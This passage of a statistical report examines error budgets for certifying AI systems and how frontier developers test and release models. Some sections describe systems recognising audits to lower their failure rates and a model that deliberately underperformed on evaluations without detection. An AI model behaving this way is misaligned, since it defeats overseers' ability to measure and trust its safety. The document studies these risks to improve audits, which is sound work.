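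The advantage of alpha-investing is its guarantee, which matters when many returning systems are bad. If all 24 were borderline, fixed reset would have a 58% chance of certifying at least one of them, compared with at most 5% under alpha-investing. The simulation's assumption that 70% of systems are acceptable could easily be too optimistic for systems that return after an alarm.

### When certification becomes impossible

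So few acceptable systems were certified under halving because the audit stayed at 400 trials while the test level fell. The table shows results for a system with a true failure rate of 2%.

| Certification | Test level | Failures allowed in 400 trials | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 11 | 89% |
| 2 | 1.25% | 10 | 82% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 7 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 4 | 10% |
| 15 | 0.00015% | 2 | 1.3% |
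| 21 | 0.000002% | 0 | 0.03% |
| 26 | less than one in a billion | even 0 is too many | 0% |

From the 21st certification on, the system must get through the whole audit without a failure. If its failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is

$$(1-p)^n = 0.98^{400} \approx 0.03\%.$$

A system exactly at the limit has probability $(1-\tau)^n$ of completing the audit without a failure, which is $0.95^{400}$, or about 1.2 in a billion. This is the lowest its chance of passing can be while certification is still possible. Once the test level falls below that, no system can pass, and the schedule has reached alpha-death. Doubling the audit to 800 trials would postpone this point from the 26th certification to the 55th.

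A lifetime error budget is more practical than the comparison suggests. If the regulator knew there would be 24 certifications, it could divide the 5% equally and run each test at about the 0.21% level. An acceptable system would then pass a 400-trial audit 59% of the time. With 700 trials, it would pass 93% of the time, nearly as often as under fixed reset, and the chance of any false certification would still be at most 5%. If the number of certifications is unknown, the slower schedule $1/[k(k+1)]$ would certify 35% of acceptable systems over the first 24 rounds with 400 trials each time, and larger audits would raise that percentage.

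The value of the extra trials depends on the fallback. Suppose human staff fail at 1% of tasks and the acceptable system at 2%. Keeping the system out of service then prevents one failure per hundred tasks, which isn't worthwhile if having staff do those hundred tasks costs more than one failure. DeVadoss points out that a regulator who counts only failures will never notice this, because withdrawing the system always lowers the count.

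### Small groups of users

A low average failure rate can hide a high rate for a small group, such as speakers of one language. In one calculation, the system fails 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of use, and 2% of the time for everyone else. The average is 2.13%, well below the 5% limit. An audit of 400 trials certifies this system 85% of the time, and an audit of 1,600 trials almost every time. A larger audit doesn't expose the group's failure rate because it tests only whether the average is below the limit, which it is.

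A guarantee for the group itself needs enough trials from that group. For an 80% chance of certifying the system at a true failure rate of 2%, the auditor needs 312 trials from the group. If the auditor samples in proportion to use, only one trial in a hundred comes from this group, so the whole audit must have

$$\frac{312}{0.01} = 31{,}200$$

trials. For a group that makes up 10% of use, the total is 3,120. An ordinary audit of 400 trials contains about four from the 1% group, whereas a 5% limit requires at least 72 trials even if none of them fail.

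The hundredfold increase in work applies only to proportional sampling. An auditor who can identify the group's cases before judging the results needs to judge only 312 of them, although finding them may still mean looking through about 31,200 tasks. This saves most of the work if the results are hard to judge and the group's cases are easy to identify.

The number of cases needed to certify a group usually depends less on the number of groups than on how close the system's error rate is to the limit. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many cases give an 80% chance of certifying a group when the limit is a 10% error rate and the total error budget is 5%. At a true error rate of 5%, a single group needs 179 cases, and fifty groups sharing the budget equally need 450 each. At a true error rate of 9%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407. The groups have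 to share the budget only because each gets its own certificate. A single certificate that requires every group to pass, like a gate with many criteria, wouldn't need the budget to be split.

Developers can also merge groups to reduce the data they need. Priye and colleagues search for groupings that certify as much of a system's traffic as possible, but they note that this measure can give too little weight to a rare group that matters more than its share of use. Merging a badly served group into a large one can also hide the problem again.

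### One budget for the whole firm

A firm could get around a lifetime error budget by registering a failed deployment as a new one. It could also split one customer-service system into ten deployments, each with its own 5% budget. The risk of at least one false certification could then be as high as 50%, by the union bound.

The proposed remedy is a single budget $\alpha^*$ for the firm, which the firm divides among its deployments. Deployment $i$ gets the share

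$$\alpha_i = w_i\,\alpha^*, \qquad \sum_i w_i \le 1.$$

This is weighted Bonferroni, so the guarantee holds for any weights the firm fixes before the audits. Splitting a deployment now divides its budget among the parts instead of giving each part a full budget. If the firm gives one deployment half of a 5% budget and that deployment uses the halving schedule, its first certification has a level of 1.25% and its fifth has 0.08%.

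If the firm chooses the weights, it can certify more with the same error budget. Priye and colleagues certified more traffic, under the same overall guarantee, by reallocating the budget among groups. But a firm will probably give the largest shares to its most profitable products, where a false certification may also do the most harm. A regulator could prevent this by capping the shares for dangerous uses.

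A firm-wide budget also makes audits harder for large firms to pass. With a hundred deployments and equal weights, each gets a level of 0.05%, and an acceptable system passes a 400-trial audit only 31% of the time. This gives the firm a reason to move products into subsidiaries. The rule therefore works only if whoever checks the certificates, such as an app store, knows which firm is behind each deployment.

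### Audits that the system can recognise

An error budget assumes that the system fails as often in the audit as in real use. Suppose it recognises each audit task with probability $d$, and that recognition lowers its failure rate from $p$ to $p(1-\varepsilon)$. Its failure rate in the audit is then $p(1-d\varepsilon)$, and the chance of a false certification is

$$\Pr\bigl(\text{Bin}(n,\,p(1-d\varepsilon)) \le k^*\bigr),$$

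where $k^*$ is the number of failures that the audit allows. The table gives this probability for 400 trials and up to 11 failures, with recognition preventing 60% of failures. All three systems are over the 5% limit.

| True failure rate | No tasks recognised | Half recognised | All recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.2% | 8.7% | 74.3% |
| 8% | almost 0% | 0.5% | 37.1% |
| 10% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 12.2% |

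A stricter test level offers little protection. If the system with a 6% failure rate recognises every task, its failure rate in the audit is 2.4%. On the fifth certification under halving, with a nominal level of 0.16%, it would pass 26% of the time. A larger audit makes the system more likely to pass because 2.4% is below the limit. With 1,600 trials at a level of 2.5%, it would pass almost every time.

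To prevent recognition, deVadoss proposes auditing a secret random sample of real use.

1. Before a period of use begins, the auditor randomly chooses which of the coming tasks to audit, for example 400 out of 100,000.
2. The auditor publishes a *cryptographic commitment* to this list. Like a sealed envelope, it hides the list from everyone else and prevents the auditor from changing it later.
3. The system handles all the tasks as usual.
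4. An independent reviewer judges the results of the chosen tasks.
5. The auditor reveals the list, and anyone can check it against the commitment.

The system sees the same thing whether or not a task is in the sample, so it fails as often on sampled tasks as on the others. The system with a 6% failure rate then has a 0.2% chance of passing, however good it is at recognising ordinary tests. The regulator can also check the certifying organisation by comparing the failure rate that organisation predicted with the results on the sample.

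The method depends on three conditions. Reviewers must be able to judge the results afterwards, which is easier for a software bug than for bad advice whose effects nobody reports. The system must not be able to observe the review while it is working. The developer must not control the reviewers, since reviewers under its control could mark failures as successes.

The audit also requires the system to be in use, so a bad system can harm people during the audit. This is a particular problem after a withdrawal, when the fallback has replaced the system. The developer could use the system again for a small share of tasks, or have it process real requests while users receive only the fallback's answers. An agent might recognise the second arrangement if its actions have no effect.

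The closest existing practice is OpenAI's method of using a new model to replay real conversations. The replay is hard for models to distinguish from real use, and users don't see the new model's answers. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used conversations only from people who allow the company to use their data to improve its models, so the sample may not represent all users. Outside auditors have no access to these private conversations. When OpenAI used a public collection instead, its predictions of how often a model would misbehave were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data.

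### What a real test would need

The simulations assume perfect graders, immediate feedback and equally harmful failures. DeVadoss designed them after drafting the theorems and describes them as illustrations of size, not as an independent test. DeVadoss later added the case of unacceptable systems exactly at the limit, because the original plan used only systems with an 8% failure rate, which hardly ever passed.

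The proposed next study would use a real software agent on tasks that a program can grade. The auditor would publish a commitment before each period. In some runs, the researchers would let the agent see which tasks were in the audit, to measure how much this changes its behaviour. They would also compare halving and alpha-investing over at least twenty real recertifications, using test environments built by an independent team.

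The proposal would fail the study if leaking the audit list made no difference, or if the alpha-investing ratio exceeded 5%. The second criterion is too strict for a single series. With sixteen certifications, one of them false, the ratio is $1/(16+0.95)$, or 5.9%. In the simulations with borderline systems, a third of the alpha-investing series contained at least one false certification, even though the method was working as designed. The guarantee applies to the average over many series, so a fair test would need many series.

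## Frontier AI models: how release decisions are made now

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, or *frontier models*, run dozens of safety tests before each major release, then weigh the results and decide by judgement. Their policies set thresholds for dangerous abilities, but as far as their main published rules and summaries show, none limits the chance of a false release, either for one version or across many.

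### Thresholds and safeguards

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers. Nine of them define *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a model could help cause severe harm. One example is the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. Under the policy that METR quotes, OpenAI doesn't release a model with a "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has similar thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels. According to a summary of the framework on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, an internal body must approve a documented safety case before any broad release.

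A developer may still release a model that crosses such a threshold if it adds strong enough safeguards, such as filters that block requests about weapons. A model with a dangerous ability and weak safeguards can therefore be released if the developer's tests either miss the ability or overrate the safeguards. If each of these errors has a 5% chance, the chance of a false release can be as high as 10%. By contrast, when a model must pass every criterion to be released, an extra test never adds to the risk of a false release.

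Developers also keep testing when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company first thought its model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, then concluded that it had after gathering more evidence and running more evaluations. Repeated testing does little harm when the developer is looking for danger, because a false alarm only leads to unnecessary safeguards. But a developer who kept testing until a model looked safe would be more likely to release a dangerous one.

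### What one system card contains

A *system card* is a developer's published report on a model's tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two configurations. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users and has looser safeguards. The card's table of contents has 44 headings for safety evaluations.

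| Area | Evaluation headings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks | 8 | Predicting which altered virus shells will work |
| Cybersecurity | 9 | Exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser |
| Harmful requests and user wellbeing | 9 | Conversations about suicide and self-harm |
| Safety of agents | 7 | Resisting malicious instructions while browsing |
| Alignment | 11 | Completing a hidden side task without detection |

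This count includes a large automated audit of the model's behaviour as one evaluation and excludes monitoring of real use and reviews of training data. Some headings cover several tests, so the number of separate results is higher.

Anthropic didn't run all the evaluations on the same version of the model. It normally tested the final *snapshot*, a copy saved at the end of training. But some tests used Mythos, some used Fable, and at least one used a "helpful-only" variant without safeguards. On the company's website, safety instructions in the prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. If every change to the prompt or safeguards counts as a new version, the card covers at least four. Testing the less protected versions is usually the cautious choice, since added safeguards should only make a model refuse more. But the proof that a gate with many criteria needs no correction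 applies only if every test is valid for the version the developer releases.

The card's summary covers three thresholds. Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1, meaningful help with making a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of CB-2, the ability to replace the rare experts needed for a new weapon. The helpful-only variant scored in the range that Anthropic associates with the third threshold, harmful manipulation, on a test of running online influence campaigns. Anthropic called this result inconclusive because the test seemed to have become too easy and measured influence only on simulated people.

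That may well be the right reading of a poor test. But if a gate allows such a decision after the score is known, its false-release probability can't be calculated, because nobody can say which other scores the developer would also have set aside. The developer could have avoided this by retiring the test before running it, or by naming a better test in advance to settle an unclear result.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is closer to being measurable. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports no sustained doubling of the pace of development that the company could attribute to AI.

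Only one result in the summary of the Fable and Mythos system card, accuracy on factual questions, has error bars. Error bars are important because there are so many tests. If a developer compared a new model with its predecessor on 44 independent tests at the 5% level, and nothing had changed, about two tests would still show a significant difference, and the chance of at least one doing so would be about 90%. Readers who treat each small gain or loss in a system card as a real change will often be wrong.

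### Comparisons with earlier models

Both companies sometimes treat a decline as unimportant because it is statistically uncertain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra generally handled images at least as safely as its predecessor, and that a decline on hateful content "is not statistically significant". Opus 5.5 scored slightly below Opus 5 on election integrity, a difference Anthropic describes as within the margin of error.

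Such a result doesn't show that the new model is as safe as the old one. Suppose each model answers a separate set of 400 prompts, and the true rate of safe answers is 95% for the old model and 92% for the new one. A conventional test at the 5% level would miss the drop about 60% of the time. A guardrail with a noninferiority margin, like Spotify's, would require evidence that any loss was smaller than the margin.

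The choice of prompts can also favour the newer model. OpenAI built its main set of difficult conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly. For one set of jailbreak tests, it instructed AI attackers to find prompts that worked against earlier models. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of requests, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made up entirely of the older model's failures, the newer model will be safe on 95% of requests and the older one on none. OpenAI warns that scores on these difficult prompts don't represent real use. The scores can show whether the company fixed known weaknesses, but not whether the new model has fewer weaknesses overall.

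Tracing a decline over several releases is harder still. The scores OpenAI gives for earlier models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it first released. The company also advises against comparing scores from different system cards, because its graders, prompts and policies change. Someone who read every card could therefore still miss a series of small losses. A developer could prevent this by keeping one old version unchanged and running it on each new set of tests, as the gate for AI data analysts does with its reference analysis.

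### Many versions without a shared budget

None of the following states a false-release probability, a correction for the number of tests, or an error budget that carries over to the next version:

- the summary of the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card
- the risk conclusions in the summary of the Opus 5.5 card
- the safety overview of the GPT-6 Astra card and its sections on harmful requests and jailbreaks
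- Google DeepMind's definition of its capability levels
- the threshold rules that METR quotes from nine developers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which later system cards update, comes closest to a running account of risk. The card for Mythos 5.1 raised the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, and the card for Opus 5.5 left it there. These ratings describe the current level of risk, but they can't be added up across releases because they aren't numbers. If "very low" means a 1% chance for each of nine models, the total is at most 9%. If it means 10%, the total could be as high as 90%.

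Nine is a realistic number, since OpenAI published safety information on nine versions between 3 September and 17 November 2026. The GPT-6 Astra card and its appendices cover four, including an agent product built on Astra. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers updates to two of those four, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra, and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two more. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only ten weeks after version 5.1.

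If all nine OpenAI versions had been exactly at an unacceptable limit, and each had a 5% chance of passing an independent test, the chance of at least one false release would have been 37%. The same pace would produce more than forty versions a year. If a lifetime error budget of 5% were divided among versions using the schedule $1/[k(k+1)]$, the fortieth version would need 1,035 prompts without a harmful response to meet a 1% harm limit, compared with 368 for the first. That would be a small test for OpenAI, which ran Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in a simulation.

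Changing criteria would limit what such a budget could guarantee. OpenAI's October update has a heading for multi-turn jailbreaks but none for the safety of agents' actions, and the reverse is true of the Terra addendum. Anthropic's Risk Report lists new thresholds for AI research and for novel weapons. The union bound still holds if the developer fixes each version's criteria before testing that version, but the guarantee is then only that every version met the criteria set for it.

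The budget would also have to count repairs and retests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes such a case. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, received early access on 26 October and tested whether the model refused to help customers evade the safety screening of DNA orders. With OpenAI's external filters turned off, an early variant rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request in the test. All variants with the full production safeguards refused throughout.

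Outside testing worked as it should here, because it found a weakness in time for OpenAI to fix it. But as with any reused test, a perfect score on the test that prompted the fix is weaker evidence than a perfect score on new requests.

### Changes that nobody announces

A test result applies only to the version the developer tested. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined whether outsiders can tell if the model they use is the one in the published evaluation. It scored nine companies that offer their own models through an *API*, a connection for other companies' software.

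| Practice | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Publish numerical safety results | 7 |
| Compare safety between versions | 6 |
| Document substantial new evaluations for major releases | 6 |
| Mark safety-relevant changes in release notes | 2 |
| Name the exact version evaluated | 1 |
| Let outsiders verify that the model in use is the one evaluated | 0 |

Anthropic is the only company that names the exact version, but Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit. Some of its figures for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal snapshots. This guards against underestimating a danger, but the figures may not describe the released model.

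A company can change an AI model without changing its name. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it changed through ten documented releases. A customer who tested it at the start and never read the release notes would have had a valid result for a model no longer in use. Companies can also change the filters, the hidden instructions or which model handles each request under the same name.

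In SecureBio's test, the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused on its own but always refused with the production safeguards in place. Weakening those safeguards after release could have made the system far more dangerous, even if the underlying model stayed the same.

No error budget covers such a change, because it never goes through the gate. Suppose a developer limits its false releases to 5% over all tested versions, then makes ten further changes without testing them. If each change has a 2% chance of making the system unacceptable, the union bound on the total risk is

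$$5\% + 10 \times 2\% = 25\%.$$

The 2% is also only a guess, whereas the 5% follows from the tests. A stricter test level would reduce only the smaller part of the total.

Abraham and Bucknall used only public information, and one person assigned the scores, although a co-author checked the evidence. Companies may keep much better records internally, so the zero in the last row means only that outsiders can't rule out the release of untested changes. Outside testing could help, but six of the nine companies either forbid benchmarking or ban competing uses in wording that might cover benchmarking.

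Better verification is technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a code calculated from its contents. An evaluator can record this code and later use it to check that the model has not changed.

### What official texts ask for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. Neither passage, as quoted by METR, limits the chance of wrongly concluding that a model is below a threshold. A developer could meet both requirements with a test too small to detect the capability in question, unless a regulator asked about the test's statistical power.

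Proposed guidelines from the US standards agency NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute deal with uncertainty more directly. They ask evaluators to report confidence intervals and correct for errors by AI graders, according to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026). Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 papers on AI benchmarks report any statistics, so confidence intervals would be an improvement. But separate intervals don't correct for the number of criteria or versions tested.

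The rules on repeating evaluations are also vague. Abraham and Bucknall point out that they often depend on whether a change is "material" or "substantial", with no definition of what behaviour would count. The European Commission's threshold, based on computing power, mainly covers further training and leaves out many changes to filters and hidden instructions.

One proposal is to tie each kind of change to a required response in advance, much as change control plans do for medical devices. A large change in dangerous abilities or refusals would require a full new evaluation. A measurable shift in the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation, and any change to filters, tools or hidden instructions would require disclosure. A developer could still keep the model's answers to the fixed prompts stable while other behaviour changed, so some of the prompts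 would have to stay secret. Disclosure alone would be too weak for an error budget, because a changed filter needs a new test.

### What a clean result shows about rare harms

The most serious harms may be so rare that they never appear in a test. For various true harm rates, the table gives Kaur's calculations of how often a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, would find no harm, and how many clean prompts are needed for 95% confidence that the rate is lower. The last column applies the lifetime budget above to the fortieth version.

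| True harm rate | Chance that 520 prompts find nothing | Clean prompts for one test at 5% | Clean prompts for the fortieth version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 1,035 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 2,995 | about 10,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 | about 104,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | about 1.04 million |

Each tenfold reduction in the limit requires ten times as many prompts, while the budget for forty versions requires about 3.5 times as many. The main obstacle to testing for rare harms is therefore their rarity rather than the correction for many versions.

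A clean result is still evidence about the harm rate. After 520 clean prompts, the upper confidence bound on that rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. The strength of the evidence depends on which rates are being compared. Suppose a developer considers rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely. After 520 clean prompts, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to 44%, and one harmful answer among the 520 would have raised it to 61%. Kaur concludes that existing tests can provide strong evidence about common harms and very little about rare ones.

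Related prompts weaken the evidence further. If 520 prompts come in groups of ten similar ones, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 274 independent prompts, which is slightly too few for a 1% limit.

The rate of harmful output also depends on whether it is measured per prompt or per response. In one test of Claude 2, 4 of 328 prompts led to a response that graders rated as more harmful than a fixed refusal. But the model answered each prompt five times, so the share of harmful responses, which is what users would experience, can't be calculated from the published numbers.

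Skilled attackers can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. Kaur calculates that, if a fixed list is used to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to match the evidence from one failed campaign. These success rates are invented, and developers rarely publish real ones. To measure the success rate against dangerous models, a developer would have to run the same campaign on a model that it knows has the dangerous ability. A campaign that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence, even if its success rate is high. A hundred prompts in which an expert builds on earlier answers count as one campaign, not as a hundred independent trials.

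Even an accurately measured low failure rate can allow frequent harm. OpenAI reports that resistance to hidden malicious instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79% on one test. If attempts were independent, an attacker would now need about 330 of them for an even chance of success, compared with about 18 before. This is a large improvement, but an automated attacker can easily make 330 attempts. OpenAI's tests of longer jailbreaks therefore count the model as successful only if it withstands every one of a given number of attempts.

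### Errors that no test level covers

There is a good argument that developers should worry less about chance errors, because other mistakes can be much larger. A test with too little expert effort may miss a dangerous ability. Seven of the twelve policies that METR compared include plans to bring out a model's full abilities, but outside evaluators often have little time for this. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists access times that an AI model compiled from public documents, with spot checks. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, another evaluator, gave no formal assessment of that model because it would have needed much longer to develop the experiments. According to the same list, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations under the EU code.

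Scores can also be wrong because of simple mistakes. Nineteen days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health test because it had set up the test wrongly. Running more questions with the same settings wouldn't have fixed the error.

AI graders can also introduce bias, even when they agree closely with human graders. Arawjo found in simulations that, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, false positives were most likely when agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a very consistent grader adds little random noise, so even a small bias looks statistically significant. Arawjo recommends estimating the bias from a sample that people have also graded, then correcting the results. Like Lonkar's correction for self-improving agents, this requires human grading for every comparison.

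Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. OpenAI names awareness of being tested as a limitation of Astra's alignment evaluations, and Anthropic acknowledges in its Risk Report that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily make a model behave better, but if it does, even a very large test could pass an unacceptable model, as the calculations for recognisable audits show. Reading the model's reasoning may not reveal whether this has happened. OpenAI found that when researchers told Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected.

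Chance error is the part of the risk that a developer can calculate and limit, often with modest effort. Suppose there is a 20% chance that all of a developer's tests share a blind spot, which would certainly lead to a false release. Suppose also that nine versions are exactly at the unacceptable limit, and that each has a 5% chance of passing if the tests are sound. The total chance of a false release is then about 50%. A lifetime error limit of 5%, covering all nine versions together, would reduce it to 24%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the blind spot, so an even stricter limit would achieve little, and the developer should work on better tests instead.

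Those numbers assume versions right at the limit. Sound tests rarely give wrong results for versions that are clearly safe or clearly unsafe, so the budget changes the total very little in those cases. The case for a budget therefore depends on how close real models are to the limits and how large the tests are, which outsiders can seldom find out. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful cases and the exact number tested.
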